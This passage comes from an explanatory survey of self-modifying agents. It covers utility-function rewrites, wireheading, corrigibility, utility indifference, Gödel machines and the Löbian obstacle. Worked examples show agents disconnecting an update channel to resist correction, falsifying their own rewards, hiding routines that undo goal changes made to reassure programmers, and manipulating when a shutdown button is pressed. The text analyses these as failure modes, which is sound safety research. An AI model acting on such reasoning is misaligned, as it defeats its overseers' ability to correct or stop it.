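- Afternoon: U(pear, 9 coins) > U(apple, 9.5 coins)

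Together, the two trades imply that the program prefers a pear and 9 coins to a pear and 10 coins. If the program prefers more coins to fewer, no utility function over final holdings explains both trades. We could check that assumption by offering to take a coin from the program for nothing.

A utility function that includes time explains the program's choices. One such function adds 1 for each hour the program holds an apple before noon, adds 1 for each hour it holds a pear between noon and 5 p.m., and subtracts 1 for each coin it spends.

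| Swaps | Fruit held at the right time | Coins spent | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 0 | 5 |
| Morning only | 3 hours | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Morning and noon | 8 hours | 1 | 7 |

Making both swaps is best. On this description, nobody has exploited the program, which has in effect paid a coin to have an apple for the morning. Everitt and colleagues allow such utility functions because they define utility over the whole history, whose length indicates the time.

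The disadvantage, as with the redescribed courier choices in the previous section, is that the new function is less informative. We could explain almost any series of swaps by assigning a different favourite fruit to every hour of every day. A list of today's favourites doesn't let us predict tomorrow's, whereas a rule such as "apples until noon, then pears, every day" gives a prediction that could turn out wrong.

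A program would make the same two trades if it ranked apples first all morning and then, at noon, overwrote its utility function with one that ranks pears first. So we can't tell from the trades alone whether the program has one utility function that includes time or two that don't. Offering to block the rewrite might show which it has, depending on how the program values its own rewrites.

### When the environment can write to the code

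So far, only inputs have affected the program, but on real hardware other things can affect it too. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

Suppose a technician changes the constant in line 4 from 0 to 1 before the program receives any input. After an input of 0, the program now outputs 1 instead of 0. The history is the same with or without the change, because the observations don't include it, so no function from histories to actions can give both outputs. If the computer logs every outside change to its code, we can count the log entries as observations and describe the program with a single policy again. This works for a technician's edits, but it would be hard to log every physical change to the circuit board, such as damage from a rock.

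In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) deal with this by moving the agent into its environment in stages. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment in a very broad class, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is outside the environment, which can neither read its code nor damage it. It also needs unlimited computation, so a machine that implemented it would calculate forever and never act.

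AIXI's position outside the environment causes trouble even in theory. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not computable even in that sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among those the first considers. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, focus on a possible remedy, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else, and prove that commonly alleged failures of AIXI as an embedded agent do occur.

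Orseau and Ring first limit the time and memory that the external agent can use at each step. Within those limits, it must choose an action and the code it will run next. It can rewrite itself, but the environment still has no access to its code.

The environment stores the agent's code. The agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will run, which might differ from the proposal. Such an agent could predict that its programmers will give it a new sensor or more efficient code next month. AIXI can't predict this even in principle.

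When the environment can read a program's code, the program's policy alone doesn't determine how well it does. Orseau and Ring note that for any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Our self-editing program and its fixed equivalent have the same policy, but an environment that reads their code could reward one and not the other. We can therefore use the fixed policy to predict the program's outputs, but not always its rewards.

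At this stage a separate machine, with no limit on its power, still runs the code. In the final version, the environment does that too, as the physical world runs a real computer. The agent therefore gets only as much computation as the environment provides, and its actions could improve or destroy the hardware it runs on. Orseau and Ring define the best initial program, π∗, as follows:

π∗ = the π₁ of at most *l* bits with the highest V(π₁)

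V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The symbols mean:

- π₁ is the initial program, and *l* is the greatest length that the programmers are prepared to write. Later versions can be longer.
- πₜ is what the agent has become at step *t*, including its code and memory. The sum is over every possible πₜ.
- ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) is the probability that the environment produces πₜ, given everything the agent has been so far.
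- u is the utility function, which gives a number from 0 to 1 to the sequence up to step *t*.
- γₜ is the weight that step *t* receives. The weights for all steps add up to 1.
- V is the expected weighted utility of all the steps still to come. It appears on both sides because the value at one step includes the value from the next step onwards.

Anything the agent does, senses or rewrites is part of the change from one π to the next, so the equation has no separate terms for actions or observations.

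Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The initial program is a pattern of cells in a small square. Part of the pattern is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 at each step where the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose the designers don't know what surrounds the square, and only the second and third steps count, each with a weight of 0.5. They estimate that the heart of a simple pattern has a 0.8 chance of surviving each step, while the heart of one that dodges gliders has a 0.9 chance. A heart that has been hit never recovers.

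- Simple pattern: 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.72
- Dodging pattern: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.855

The designers choose the dodging pattern. They needed the utility function to make this choice, but the pattern doesn't need to contain it. It might consist only of cells that react to an approaching glider. Orseau and Ring argue more generally that the utility function and the weights are essential to defining the best initial program, but that the program need not represent them in any way. So protecting a stored utility function from edits can't be a general requirement for keeping a program pursuing its goal, since the best program might not store one.

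Choosing a program this way avoids a problem of self-reference. An embedded agent changes its environment by calculating, so a full calculation of its actions' effects would have to include the effects of the calculation itself. Orseau and Ring's definition compares the programs from outside, and the best program may or may not reason about itself, depending on whether that helps.

However, the boundary of the agent becomes a matter of choice. After the first few steps, the pattern may have drifted out of its original square or mixed with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring suggest treating later values of π as a window onto whichever part of the environment the utility function evaluates, which could even be the whole grid. Whether a change counts as a rewrite by the program or as an event in the world then depends on where we put the edge of the window.

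The equation is also far from something an engineer could solve. Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about ρ, which would have to describe the universe we live in. They also concede that their approach could be seen as a step backward for narrow AI (systems built for a limited task), because it makes the agent's actions harder to reason about. For a parcel dispatcher with protected memory, a list of actions and observations is much easier to work with, as long as the designers remember that they are assuming the memory is protected.

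## Choosing the utility function that judges a rewrite

A program that can replace its own utility function could rate the replacement by the function it has now or by the one it would have afterwards, and the two often give different ratings. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designer expects the program to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives every position the top score, including lost ones.

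In the model from the previous section, each action pairs a move in the world with the name of the next policy. Some policies have no name, but this doesn't matter here because we can always add a name for an optimal one. Everitt and colleagues also describe a second version in which the program chooses its next utility function and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. A program that chooses its current policy or utility function again doesn't change.

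In the model, the program can make any rewrite at any step. Real programs have fewer options, but a proof that the model's program won't make harmful rewrites also covers them. The model also assumes, less realistically, that the program knows what each rewrite would do. A real program would have to learn this, and Everitt and colleagues leave that for later work.

They also assume that utility functions and beliefs are *modification-independent*. A modification-independent utility function depends on the moves and observations in the history, but not on which rewrites the program made. A program with modification-independent beliefs expects the world to react to a chess move the same way whichever code produced the move.

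### Three ways to value a rewrite

Let *h* be the history so far, *a* an action (including any rewrite) and *e* the observation that follows. The program currently has utility function *u* and policy π, and the action installs *u*′ and π′, which may be the same as before. E stands for the average over possible observations, and γ is the discount. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the value Q of an action:

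- Hedonistic: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*′(*hae*) + γ × V(π, *hae*)]
- Ignorant: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*(*hae*) + γ × V(π, *hae*)]
- Realistic: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*(*hae*) + γ × V(π′, *hae*)]

V is the value of continuing with the given policy, and each kind of agent calculates this value by its own formula. The ignorant and realistic agents use *u* throughout the calculation, however many rewrites they plan, whereas the hedonistic agent switches to the new utility function at each rewrite.

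| Agent | Utility function that rates future steps | Policy that the agent expects to choose future actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at each step | Its current one |
| Ignorant | Its current one | Its current one |
| Realistic | Its current one | The one it will actually be running |

Suppose the chess program has a discount factor of 0.9 and gets 0.6 utility a step, as measured by its original function. It can install the constant function "return 1" while making its next move, which will still be a good one. After that, it will have no reason to prefer one move to another, and will get only 0.1 a step by the original function. A constant utility of *c* a step has a discounted total of *c* + 0.9*c* + 0.81*c* + … = 10*c*.

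- The hedonistic agent rates every step after the change at 1, for a total of 10. Without the change, it expects 10 × 0.6 = 6. It makes the change.
- The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well whatever it installs, and rates the games by the original function. It gets 6 with the change and 6 without, so it has no preference.
- The realistic agent expects 0.6 for this step and 0.1 for each later one, or 0.6 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.1) = 1.5. Without the change, it expects 6. It refuses.

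Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, given what the program will actually do. By that measure the hedonistic agent gets 1.5, although it expected 10. The ignorant agent gets 6 or 1.5, depending on how its code breaks ties.

Teaching the hedonistic agent to predict its own future moves would not help. It would predict its bad moves but still rate each one at 1 and expect a total of 10. All three agents start with the same utility function and behave differently because of the formula that applies it, so a designer needs to check that formula as well as the utility function in the program's code.

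### The theorems

The chess example is typical. Everitt and colleagues prove that installing the constant function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever else the agent does at the same time (their Theorem 14). Utilities in the model never exceed 1, so with a discount of 0.9 no plan can be worth more than 10, and installing the constant function achieves 10. They consider the hedonistic agent the most dangerous of the three designs. In the worst case, the program would act only to survive and keep receiving its scores, and might be hard to stop. It might instead do nothing to avoid being switched off, and they leave open when each outcome would occur.

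An ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in the rewrite they install at one step (Theorem 15). It predicts its later actions from its current policy in both cases, and neither the world nor the utility function depends on the rewrite, so it predicts the same future for both plans.

This indifference is dangerous because even the smallest advantage can outweigh any damage to the program. An ignorant Mars rover would drive over a rock that was going to wreck its computer if the route saved a second, because it would expect to keep working as before. A program could make the same mistake even if it had an accurate model of its own circuits, if it still used the ignorant formula to choose.

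For a realistic agent, every later policy that it actually installs is as good as its original policy, by its original utility function (Theorem 16). The proof goes step by step:

1. The program starts with an optimal policy, so its first action is the best available.
2. Suppose its action at some later step is also the best available, but installs a policy that would play badly after one possible reply from the opponent.
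3. The program could have made the same move and installed the original policy instead. This would do at least as well after every other reply, and better after that one.
4. The program gives every reply some probability, so keeping the original policy has the higher average. The action in step 2 was therefore not the best available, which is a contradiction.
5. So the policy it installs is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

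The theorem allows the code to change. A realistic agent may install a version that makes the same moves but runs faster, or one that chooses differently between equally good moves.

A self-modifying program can be described from outside as a fixed policy. Everitt and colleagues show that the program's realistic value equals the ordinary expected utility of that policy. Provided that the world does not react to its code, the program could therefore do just as well by following a suitable policy from the start as by rewriting itself.

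Theorem 16 covers only the histories that the program can reach. A chess program that never opens with the king's pawn could install a successor that plays nonsense after that opening, without lowering its expected score. This never matters within the model, but in practice it would matter if a tester set up such a position by hand or a fault in the interface sent the wrong first move.

### Earlier versions of the claim

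Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued without a formal model that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *AI prediction case study 5* describes one of his examples, a chess computer with instructions only to play well, whose goal leads it to improve itself, restate the goal as a utility function, and defend that function.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain the reasoning with a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it still values paperclips, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and will probably keep its current goal. The chess example shows that this argument works only if the machine applies its present goal to the future and predicts that a thumbtack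 maker would make thumbtacks.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that an agent never replaces its policy if it chooses its action and next policy together, using a formula equivalent to the realistic one (Proposition 4). He assumed that the discount is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent makes a change only for a strict improvement. A strictly better policy would have to do better after some future observation, but the original policy already picks the best action and next policy after that observation.

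Hibbard's result depends largely on his rule that a program changes itself only for a strict improvement. The ignorant chess program, faced with a tie of 6 against 6, would also stay as it was under this rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result therefore shows only that an optimal agent *can* leave itself alone. Their own result allows ties to go either way and still rules out harmful changes by a realistic agent.

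Hibbard took the rule about strict improvement from Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better by its present utility function. Hibbard thought the rule reasonable because there is little point in a rewrite that gains nothing. The rule is sensible, but it only stops an ignorant agent from making rewrites that score the same as its present program. If the route over the rock saves the rover a second, an ignorant rover will count it as a strict improvement.

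Hibbard also argued that an agent can improve its predictions about the world without rewriting itself. His reason was that an agent cannot use its present predictions of the future to discover that they are wrong. It has to compare them with its past observations, which ordinary learning already does.

### Falsifying the evidence instead

A realistic chess program will not replace its utility function, but it may still cheat. Its utility function returns the latest reward, and Theorem 16 does not prevent it from altering the chessboard software to report a reward of 1 whether or not it is winning. Under the original utility function, this scores 10 and honest play scores 6. Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and treat it as a separate problem that their theorem does not cover.

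In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this kind of cheating with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. They describe their results as statements with arguments because some lack full proofs. For an agent that maximises reward, they compare a low estimate of the value of using the box with a high estimate of the value of not using it. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r* the agent's average reward without the box.

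- Using the box is worth more than P × 1.
- Not using it is worth less than P × *r* + (1 − P) × 1, since rewards never exceed 1.

The agent will certainly use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). With the chess program's average of 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. An agent that explores its surroundings can become this confident if the box is really there.

Ring and Orseau found one kind of agent that would not consistently use the box. This agent seeks knowledge because it gets more utility from less probable observations. It learns less from observations it has programmed than from the real world.

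Hibbard wanted a remedy that would also work for more ordinary goals. His agents first learn a model of the world, then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model. In one of his examples, an agent scores 1 when its previous action matches the current value of a switch it can observe. The switch keeps its value for three steps out of four and takes a random value on the other, so an agent that watches it scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 on average. An agent that falsifies its observations loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it does worse by its own utility function.

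The remedy works only if the designer's description of what to value, such as "the health of John Smith", matches something in the model that the agent learns, and it may not. Hibbard demonstrated the idea with two small examples but did not prove it for a broad class of agents. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to make observations, so it would lose the incentive to keep them accurate.

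### Utility functions that mention the code

A designer might try to prevent harmful rewrites by penalizing them in the utility function. The extreme case is Ring and Orseau's *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. This function is not modification-independent, because two histories with the same events in the world get different scores if the code changed in only one of them.

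A survival agent would refuse a rewrite that made it faster and left its behaviour the same. Everitt and colleagues give this as a reason not to penalise rewrites in general. Writing a utility function that penalises only harmful rewrites may be hard. It is also unnecessary with the realistic formula, because a utility function about chess already gives a low value to rewrites that lead to bad chess.

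An agent that cares about its own code faces another problem when its environment can alter that code. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. They argue that once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it will never take action 0 again. If the environment later became harmless, the agent would not find out, and it might miss information that would have helped it survive.

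Leaving an agent's code out of its utility function doesn't rule out self-protective behaviour. Suppose a reward-maximising agent has a delusion box, and its code can change only if the environment replaces it with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to report a reward of 0. While its own code is intact, the agent sets the box to report a reward of 1. Its reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility function, which is 1 exactly when the agent's code is intact. Ring and Orseau conclude that under these conditions the best reward-maximising agent is equivalent to the best survival agent. The conditions are artificial, and the argument is for agents that already know their environment.

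### When changing the utility function pays

The theorems of Hibbard and Everitt and colleagues assume that the world does not react to the program's code. People who can inspect a program may treat it differently depending on what they find, which may give a realistic agent good reason to change its utility function.

Omohundro had already allowed for some exceptional systems. As Miller and colleagues summarise them, a system might change its utility function because it has a preference about the form of the function itself, because the function takes up too much storage, or because it wants to make its threats credible. They develop the last of these, and give three conditions that should cover most cases:

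- The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes.
- It cares how others will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its utility function.

In an earlier draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller and colleagues describe a game between an agent and Alice, who can be nice or mean. The agent promises her a reward if she is nice. Suppose the agent's present utility function assigns 10 if Alice is nice and the agent keeps the reward, 8 if she is nice and it gives her the reward, and 2 if she is mean.

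Once Alice has been nice, the agent gets 8 if it pays and 10 if it doesn't, so it won't pay. Alice can work this out, so she is mean, and the agent gets 2. Now suppose the agent visibly changes its utility function to subtract 5 for breaking a promise. Breaking its promise would then be worth 10 − 5 = 5 and keeping it 8, so it will pay. Alice sees this and is nice, so the agent gets 8 instead of 2, as measured by its *old* utility function.

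Miller and colleagues argue that in these cases the agent can't simply behave differently and keep its old function, because changing the function is itself part of the best behaviour. They imagine a villain who uses a brain scanner to check whether your utility function has changed, and who will destroy everything you value if it hasn't, even if you act as if it has.

This is compatible with the realistic formula, because the agent still judges the change by its current utility function. But the assumption that beliefs are modification-independent fails, since Alice's choice depends on the rewrite. The agent's visible commitment helps more than anything special about utilities. If Alice could read the agent's code, a rule such as "pay Alice if she was nice" would work just as well, provided the agent could not later remove it.

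Others must be able to see the change, which is a serious restriction. An agent could show Alice a penalty and keep a hidden routine that deletes it after she has been nice. Miller and colleagues include such a routine in a story about their paperclip maker, which changes its goals to reassure its programmers and later searches its own code for a hidden routine that would change them back. An agent that plays many games might keep its promises to protect its reputation, and so have less need to change. But Miller and colleagues note that people would trust an agent's reputation less if it could rewrite its goals.

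How much an agent would change its goal depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues think an agent much more powerful than all others has no need to change its goal, while one that faces a few powerful agents will probably make some changes. Where many similar agents compete for survival, they think each might, under certain plausible conditions, give up nearly all of its original goal. These arguments come from game theory, and the strongest prediction holds only if agents can reliably read each other's goals.

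Miller and colleagues also consider whether the hedonistic kind of change is another exception. Suppose a machine with goal X stores its progress in a memory unit and finds that it can write a large number there directly. They say that we were then wrong about its goal, which was to maximise the stored number, not to achieve X. This explanation fits a program that judges changes by its present function and was always aiming at the number. It fits the hedonistic chess program less well, because that program's code contains a function about chess and it plays good chess until it finds the bug, so its fault lies in the formula.

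An environment that reads code can also reward a program for crippling itself. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) introduced the *Simpleton Gambit*. The reference entry *Simpleton Gambit* defines it as an offer of more reward than any other action would bring, which the agent can get only by making itself unable to do anything except a default action from then on. A utility maximiser accepts. Suppose the realistic chess program is offered a reward of 1 at every step if it becomes a simpleton, but will earn nothing as a simpleton if the offer is false. Its expected score from accepting is 10 times the probability that the offer is genuine. It would earn 6 by refusing, so it accepts if that probability is above 0.6. The realistic formula protects the program's abilities only when they are needed for its expected score.

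No way of judging rewrites can be best in every environment that reads code. As the previous section explained, for any agent there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and all others the full reward. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reward-maximising agent does as well as every other agent in all such environments, even in the long run. If the environment checks the code running now, a program that understood this could get the full reward by adding a blank comment to its code, but no rewrite will help if the environment checks the code the program started with.

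### Correcting a mistaken utility function

The realistic agent makes the same comparison whether or not its original function was the one its designers meant to write. Suppose they realise that they wanted a program that teaches beginners, not one that beats them. They prepare a new utility function, under which the program would earn 0.1 a step by the original function. If the program accepts the update during its next step, its expected utility is 1.5, as it was with the constant function. If it spends that step disconnecting the update channel, it earns nothing during the step but its expected utility is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so it disconnects the channel.

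Everitt and colleagues list this resistance among the drawbacks of realistic agents, along with two related ones. Designers often make a program explore by having it take occasional random actions. These usually lower its expected score, so a realistic agent may remove them. A program that learns its utility function by overwriting it as evidence comes in may also modify itself to stop learning, because each new function looks worse when judged by the current one.

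Designers can avoid the last problem by keeping the utility function fixed and building into it their uncertainty about which function is right. In Dewey's approach, as Hibbard describes it, the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each that depends on what the agent has observed. Learning changes the probabilities but not the rule that combines the functions, so the agent can learn without accepting a new utility function. But if the designers left the right function out of the pool, they again have to change something that the agent has reason to protect.

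*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives to resist. The paper concentrates on a simple case, a button that should make the program shut down safely. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what the researchers wanted from a utility function. The program should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and pass the same behaviour on to any subsystems it builds and any new version of itself. MIRI reported that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all of these conditions.

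A bonus for accepting a correction must be exactly the right size to leave the program with no preference, and that size changes with every game. In the chess example, a correction reduces the program's expected score from 6 to 1.5, so the bonus must be 4.5. With a bonus of 4, the program would still be better off without the correction, so it would resist. With a bonus of 5, it would be better off with the correction and might trick its designers into making it.

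Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, favours deliberately setting the incentive too high by giving the program the goal of being shut down. If the program escapes our control and can reach its off-button, it will press the button and do nothing worse. An unexpected shutdown would also warn its designers that it had dangerous abilities. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a program would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. Even if that is right, the approach is better suited to stopping a program than to correcting one its designers want to keep using.

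### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference* is an attempt to calculate the exact bonus for every situation. The entry *Utility indifference* in Arbital, an online reference work, describes the aim as joining two utility functions with a switch between them. The program should have an incentive to keep the switch working, even if it can rewrite itself, but no incentive to prevent or cause the switch's use.

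*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI whose goals we do not fully understand and a person ready to blow it up if it misbehaves. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator, but an AI that did not care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to. Armstrong's method makes an AI indifferent between the two results of a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, and the designers then connect X to the explosives.

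Let X = 1 trigger the correction or explosion, and let X = 0 leave the program alone. Group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Within a group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1, and U₀ the average where X = 0. The new utility function *v* is:

- *v* = *u* in worlds where X = 0 or X never takes place.
- *v* = *u* − U₁ + U₀ in worlds where X = 1.

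In the chess example, U₁ is 1.5 and U₀ is 6, so every world with a correction gains 4.5. Suppose there are two such worlds, equally likely, with utilities of 1 and 2. Their utilities become 5.5 and 6.5, which average 6. The program still prefers the better of the two worlds, but it is now indifferent to whether X comes out as 0 or 1. Armstrong proves that its decisions before X do not depend on the probability of each result. The program also will not spend a step disconnecting the update channel, because that would be worth 5.4 and leaving it alone is worth 6.

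The calculation can fail if the program discovers that X = 0 is impossible, because it would then have to average utility over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero. This is one reason Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement, whose probabilities should stay fixed and above zero.

Letting a person decide when to press the button creates another problem, often called managing the news. Suppose the chess program doesn't know whether its next opponent is strong or weak, and each is equally likely. Without a correction, it would score 4 against a strong opponent and 8 against a weak one, an average of 6. The program arranges for an organiser who knows the opponent to press the button only if the opponent is strong. All the worlds without a press now have a weak opponent, so U₀ rises to 8, and the formula raises the average in the worlds with a press to 8 too. The program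 expects 8 instead of 6, although it will not play any better. Letting a quantum measurement decide instead prevents this, because its result is independent of the opponent, but then the designers can't choose when to make a correction.

A program with utility *v* also has no reason to maintain the correction mechanism. Suppose maintenance reduces the program's utility by 0.01 in total. With the maintenance, U₀ is 5.99, and the formula gives worlds with a correction the same average. Without it, both averages are 6, so the program skips the maintenance, even if a correction would then fail. In effect, the program plans as if nobody will ever press the button, because *v* cancels out any average benefit or harm that its earlier actions cause in the worlds where someone does. For the same reason, it might build subsystems that don't stop when it does, so indifference alone doesn't meet the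 requirement that shutdown should carry over to whatever the program builds.

Armstrong was cautious about using the method in a program that improves itself. He treated the step from *u* to *v* as a filter and pointed out that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Designers could therefore code the filter centrally and check that each new utility function passes through it unchanged. He expected a program to replace one indifferent function with another unless it had a special reason not to, such as someone threatening to blow up programs with indifferent functions. But the filter adjusts only the worlds where X takes place. A new function could pass the check and still assign very high utility to misbehaving in worlds where the measurement never happens, which would give the program a reason to prevent the measurement.

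## Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

When a program doesn't know in advance what a rewrite would do, the most cautious approach is to prove that the rewrite will raise expected utility before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that does this. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs.

### How the Gödel machine works

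The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the world and can be any existing method, such as Q-learning. The other searches for proofs. Its starting point is a set of axioms, stored in the machine's own memory, which describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the initial contents of the memory, including the proof searcher's own code
- whatever the designers know about the environment
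- the rewards for events and the costs of actions and computing time
- the utility function, normally the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life
- ordinary arithmetic and probability

The memory can contain a description of itself, just as a program can be written to print its own text, which is a familiar exercise in computer science.

The searcher tries short programs, called *proof techniques*, that write proofs. They can lengthen a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the current contents of part of the memory, so every step is valid. Each technique has a probability P, which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase *i*, each technique with P of at least 1/2ⁱ runs for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. For example, a technique with a probability of 1/8 gets 1 step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. If it needs 100 steps to write its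 proof, it succeeds in phase 10, and the searcher has run techniques for at most 2,046 steps in total by the end of that phase.

A proof technique can also write a candidate program, *switchprog*, that would carry out a rewrite. The machine is looking for a proof of a *target theorem* about this candidate:

u(state at *t*₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at *t*₁ with switchbit = 0)

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. If it is 1, the machine hands control to switchprog; otherwise, it keeps searching. The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future, because checking and switching take time. Once the machine has a proof, it checks that *t*₁ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until just after *t*₁ and runs switchprog. Switchprog can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. It can also replace the utility function, provided the replacement is better according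 to the old one.

The machine only needs to prove which expected utility is higher, without calculating either one. Schmidhuber thinks this will often be easier for small rewrites than for large ones. In his example, a machine has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to find the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and plan the details on the way.

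### What "globally optimal" means here

Schmidhuber proves that if the machine's axioms are consistent, any switch it makes is *globally optimal*. For example, suppose the parcel dispatcher is a Gödel machine with 10,000 parcels left to send and an expected utility of 0.90 per parcel. Its searcher has found a rewrite that would raise this to 0.93 but delete the searcher. If the dispatcher waits for another 1,000 parcels, the searcher will find a rewrite that would raise the expected utility to 0.95 per parcel.

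- Switch now: 10,000 × 0.93 = 9,300
- Keep searching: 1,000 × 0.90 + 9,000 × 0.95 = 9,450

The target theorem is false, so a machine with true axioms can't prove it and won't switch. If the first rewrite instead leaves the searcher in place, and the searcher still finds the better rewrite after 1,000 parcels, switching now is worth 1,000 × 0.93 + 9,000 × 0.95 = 9,480. The machine then switches if it finds the proof. A simpler program that only compared 0.93 with 0.90 would switch in both cases.

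So "globally optimal" means that switching is better than waiting for anything else this searcher would find. I think the name is too strong, because there may be far better programs that the searcher would never find or could never prove to be better. Schmidhuber accepts that the result is relative to the initial searcher and the limits of provability. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent system of this kind leaves some true statements unproved, and one can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem and so runs its initial software forever.

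The search may also take far too long. A technique 20 instructions long, in a language with ten possible instructions, has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, so the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as the technique itself. Schmidhuber notes that the machine can rewrite its searcher to remove such delays, but the slow searcher must first find a proof that this rewrite is an improvement.

Consistent axioms can still be false. If the designers included the axiom "wind never affects drones", the dispatcher could prove that it should send every parcel by drone, and the proof would be valid even if the drones lost parcels in the wind.

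Schmidhuber says that a proof of the target theorem also covers every later rewrite, because the utility of switching includes everything that follows. The proof does have to cover those rewrites, but they may depend on proofs that the machine hasn't found yet, so the machine would have to show in advance that acting on such proofs leads to good results. Even a proof that doubling the searcher's speed is an improvement seems to need this, since a faster searcher would also reach a harmful rewrite sooner if its axioms allowed one.

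### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that can do basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. We write S ⊢ φ for "S proves φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed as a statement inside S. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved:

If S ⊢ □φ → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

S can prove "if S proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. This is surprising because a mathematician who relies on S would presumably accept that sentence for every φ.

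Halbach (2026) gives a short proof of a weaker result, that no consistent system can prove □φ → φ for every φ. Suppose a system S can. Gödel's method lets us construct a statement γ that S proves equivalent to "S does not prove γ".

1. By the construction of γ, S proves that if S proves γ, then γ is false.
2. By assumption, S proves that if S proves γ, then γ is true.
3. So S proves that S does not prove γ.
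4. This is equivalent to γ, so S proves γ.
5. S can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that S proves γ. This contradicts line 3, so S is inconsistent.

Löb's full theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose S proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to S as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove φ. But if S does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent, which means that S already proves φ.

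### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 MIRI draft. A *tiling agent* approves successors that are very similar to itself, so the same design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. According to Fallenstein's summary in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, their agent takes an action only if it has proved, in its own formal system, that the action achieves its goal.

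Suppose the dispatcher's goal, G, is that no drone ever flies over the school. It is considering a faster successor with the same goal, the same formal system S and the same rule. For any action *b* of the successor, it might try to argue as follows:

1. The successor takes *b* only if S proves that *b* achieves the goal, or □(*b* → G).
2. If S proves that *b* achieves the goal, then *b* does achieve it, or □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G).
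3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The dispatcher can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code. By Löb's theorem, it can prove line 2 only if it can already prove that *b* achieves the goal. The dispatcher needs to prove that whatever its successor proves is true, but it can't do so in its own proof system. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

The dispatcher could approve some successors without that premise. If the successor controlled only vans, for example, the dispatcher could prove directly that no drone would fly over the school. It could also check a successor that had only a few decisions to make. But a program often needs a more capable successor to handle situations that the program can't work through itself.

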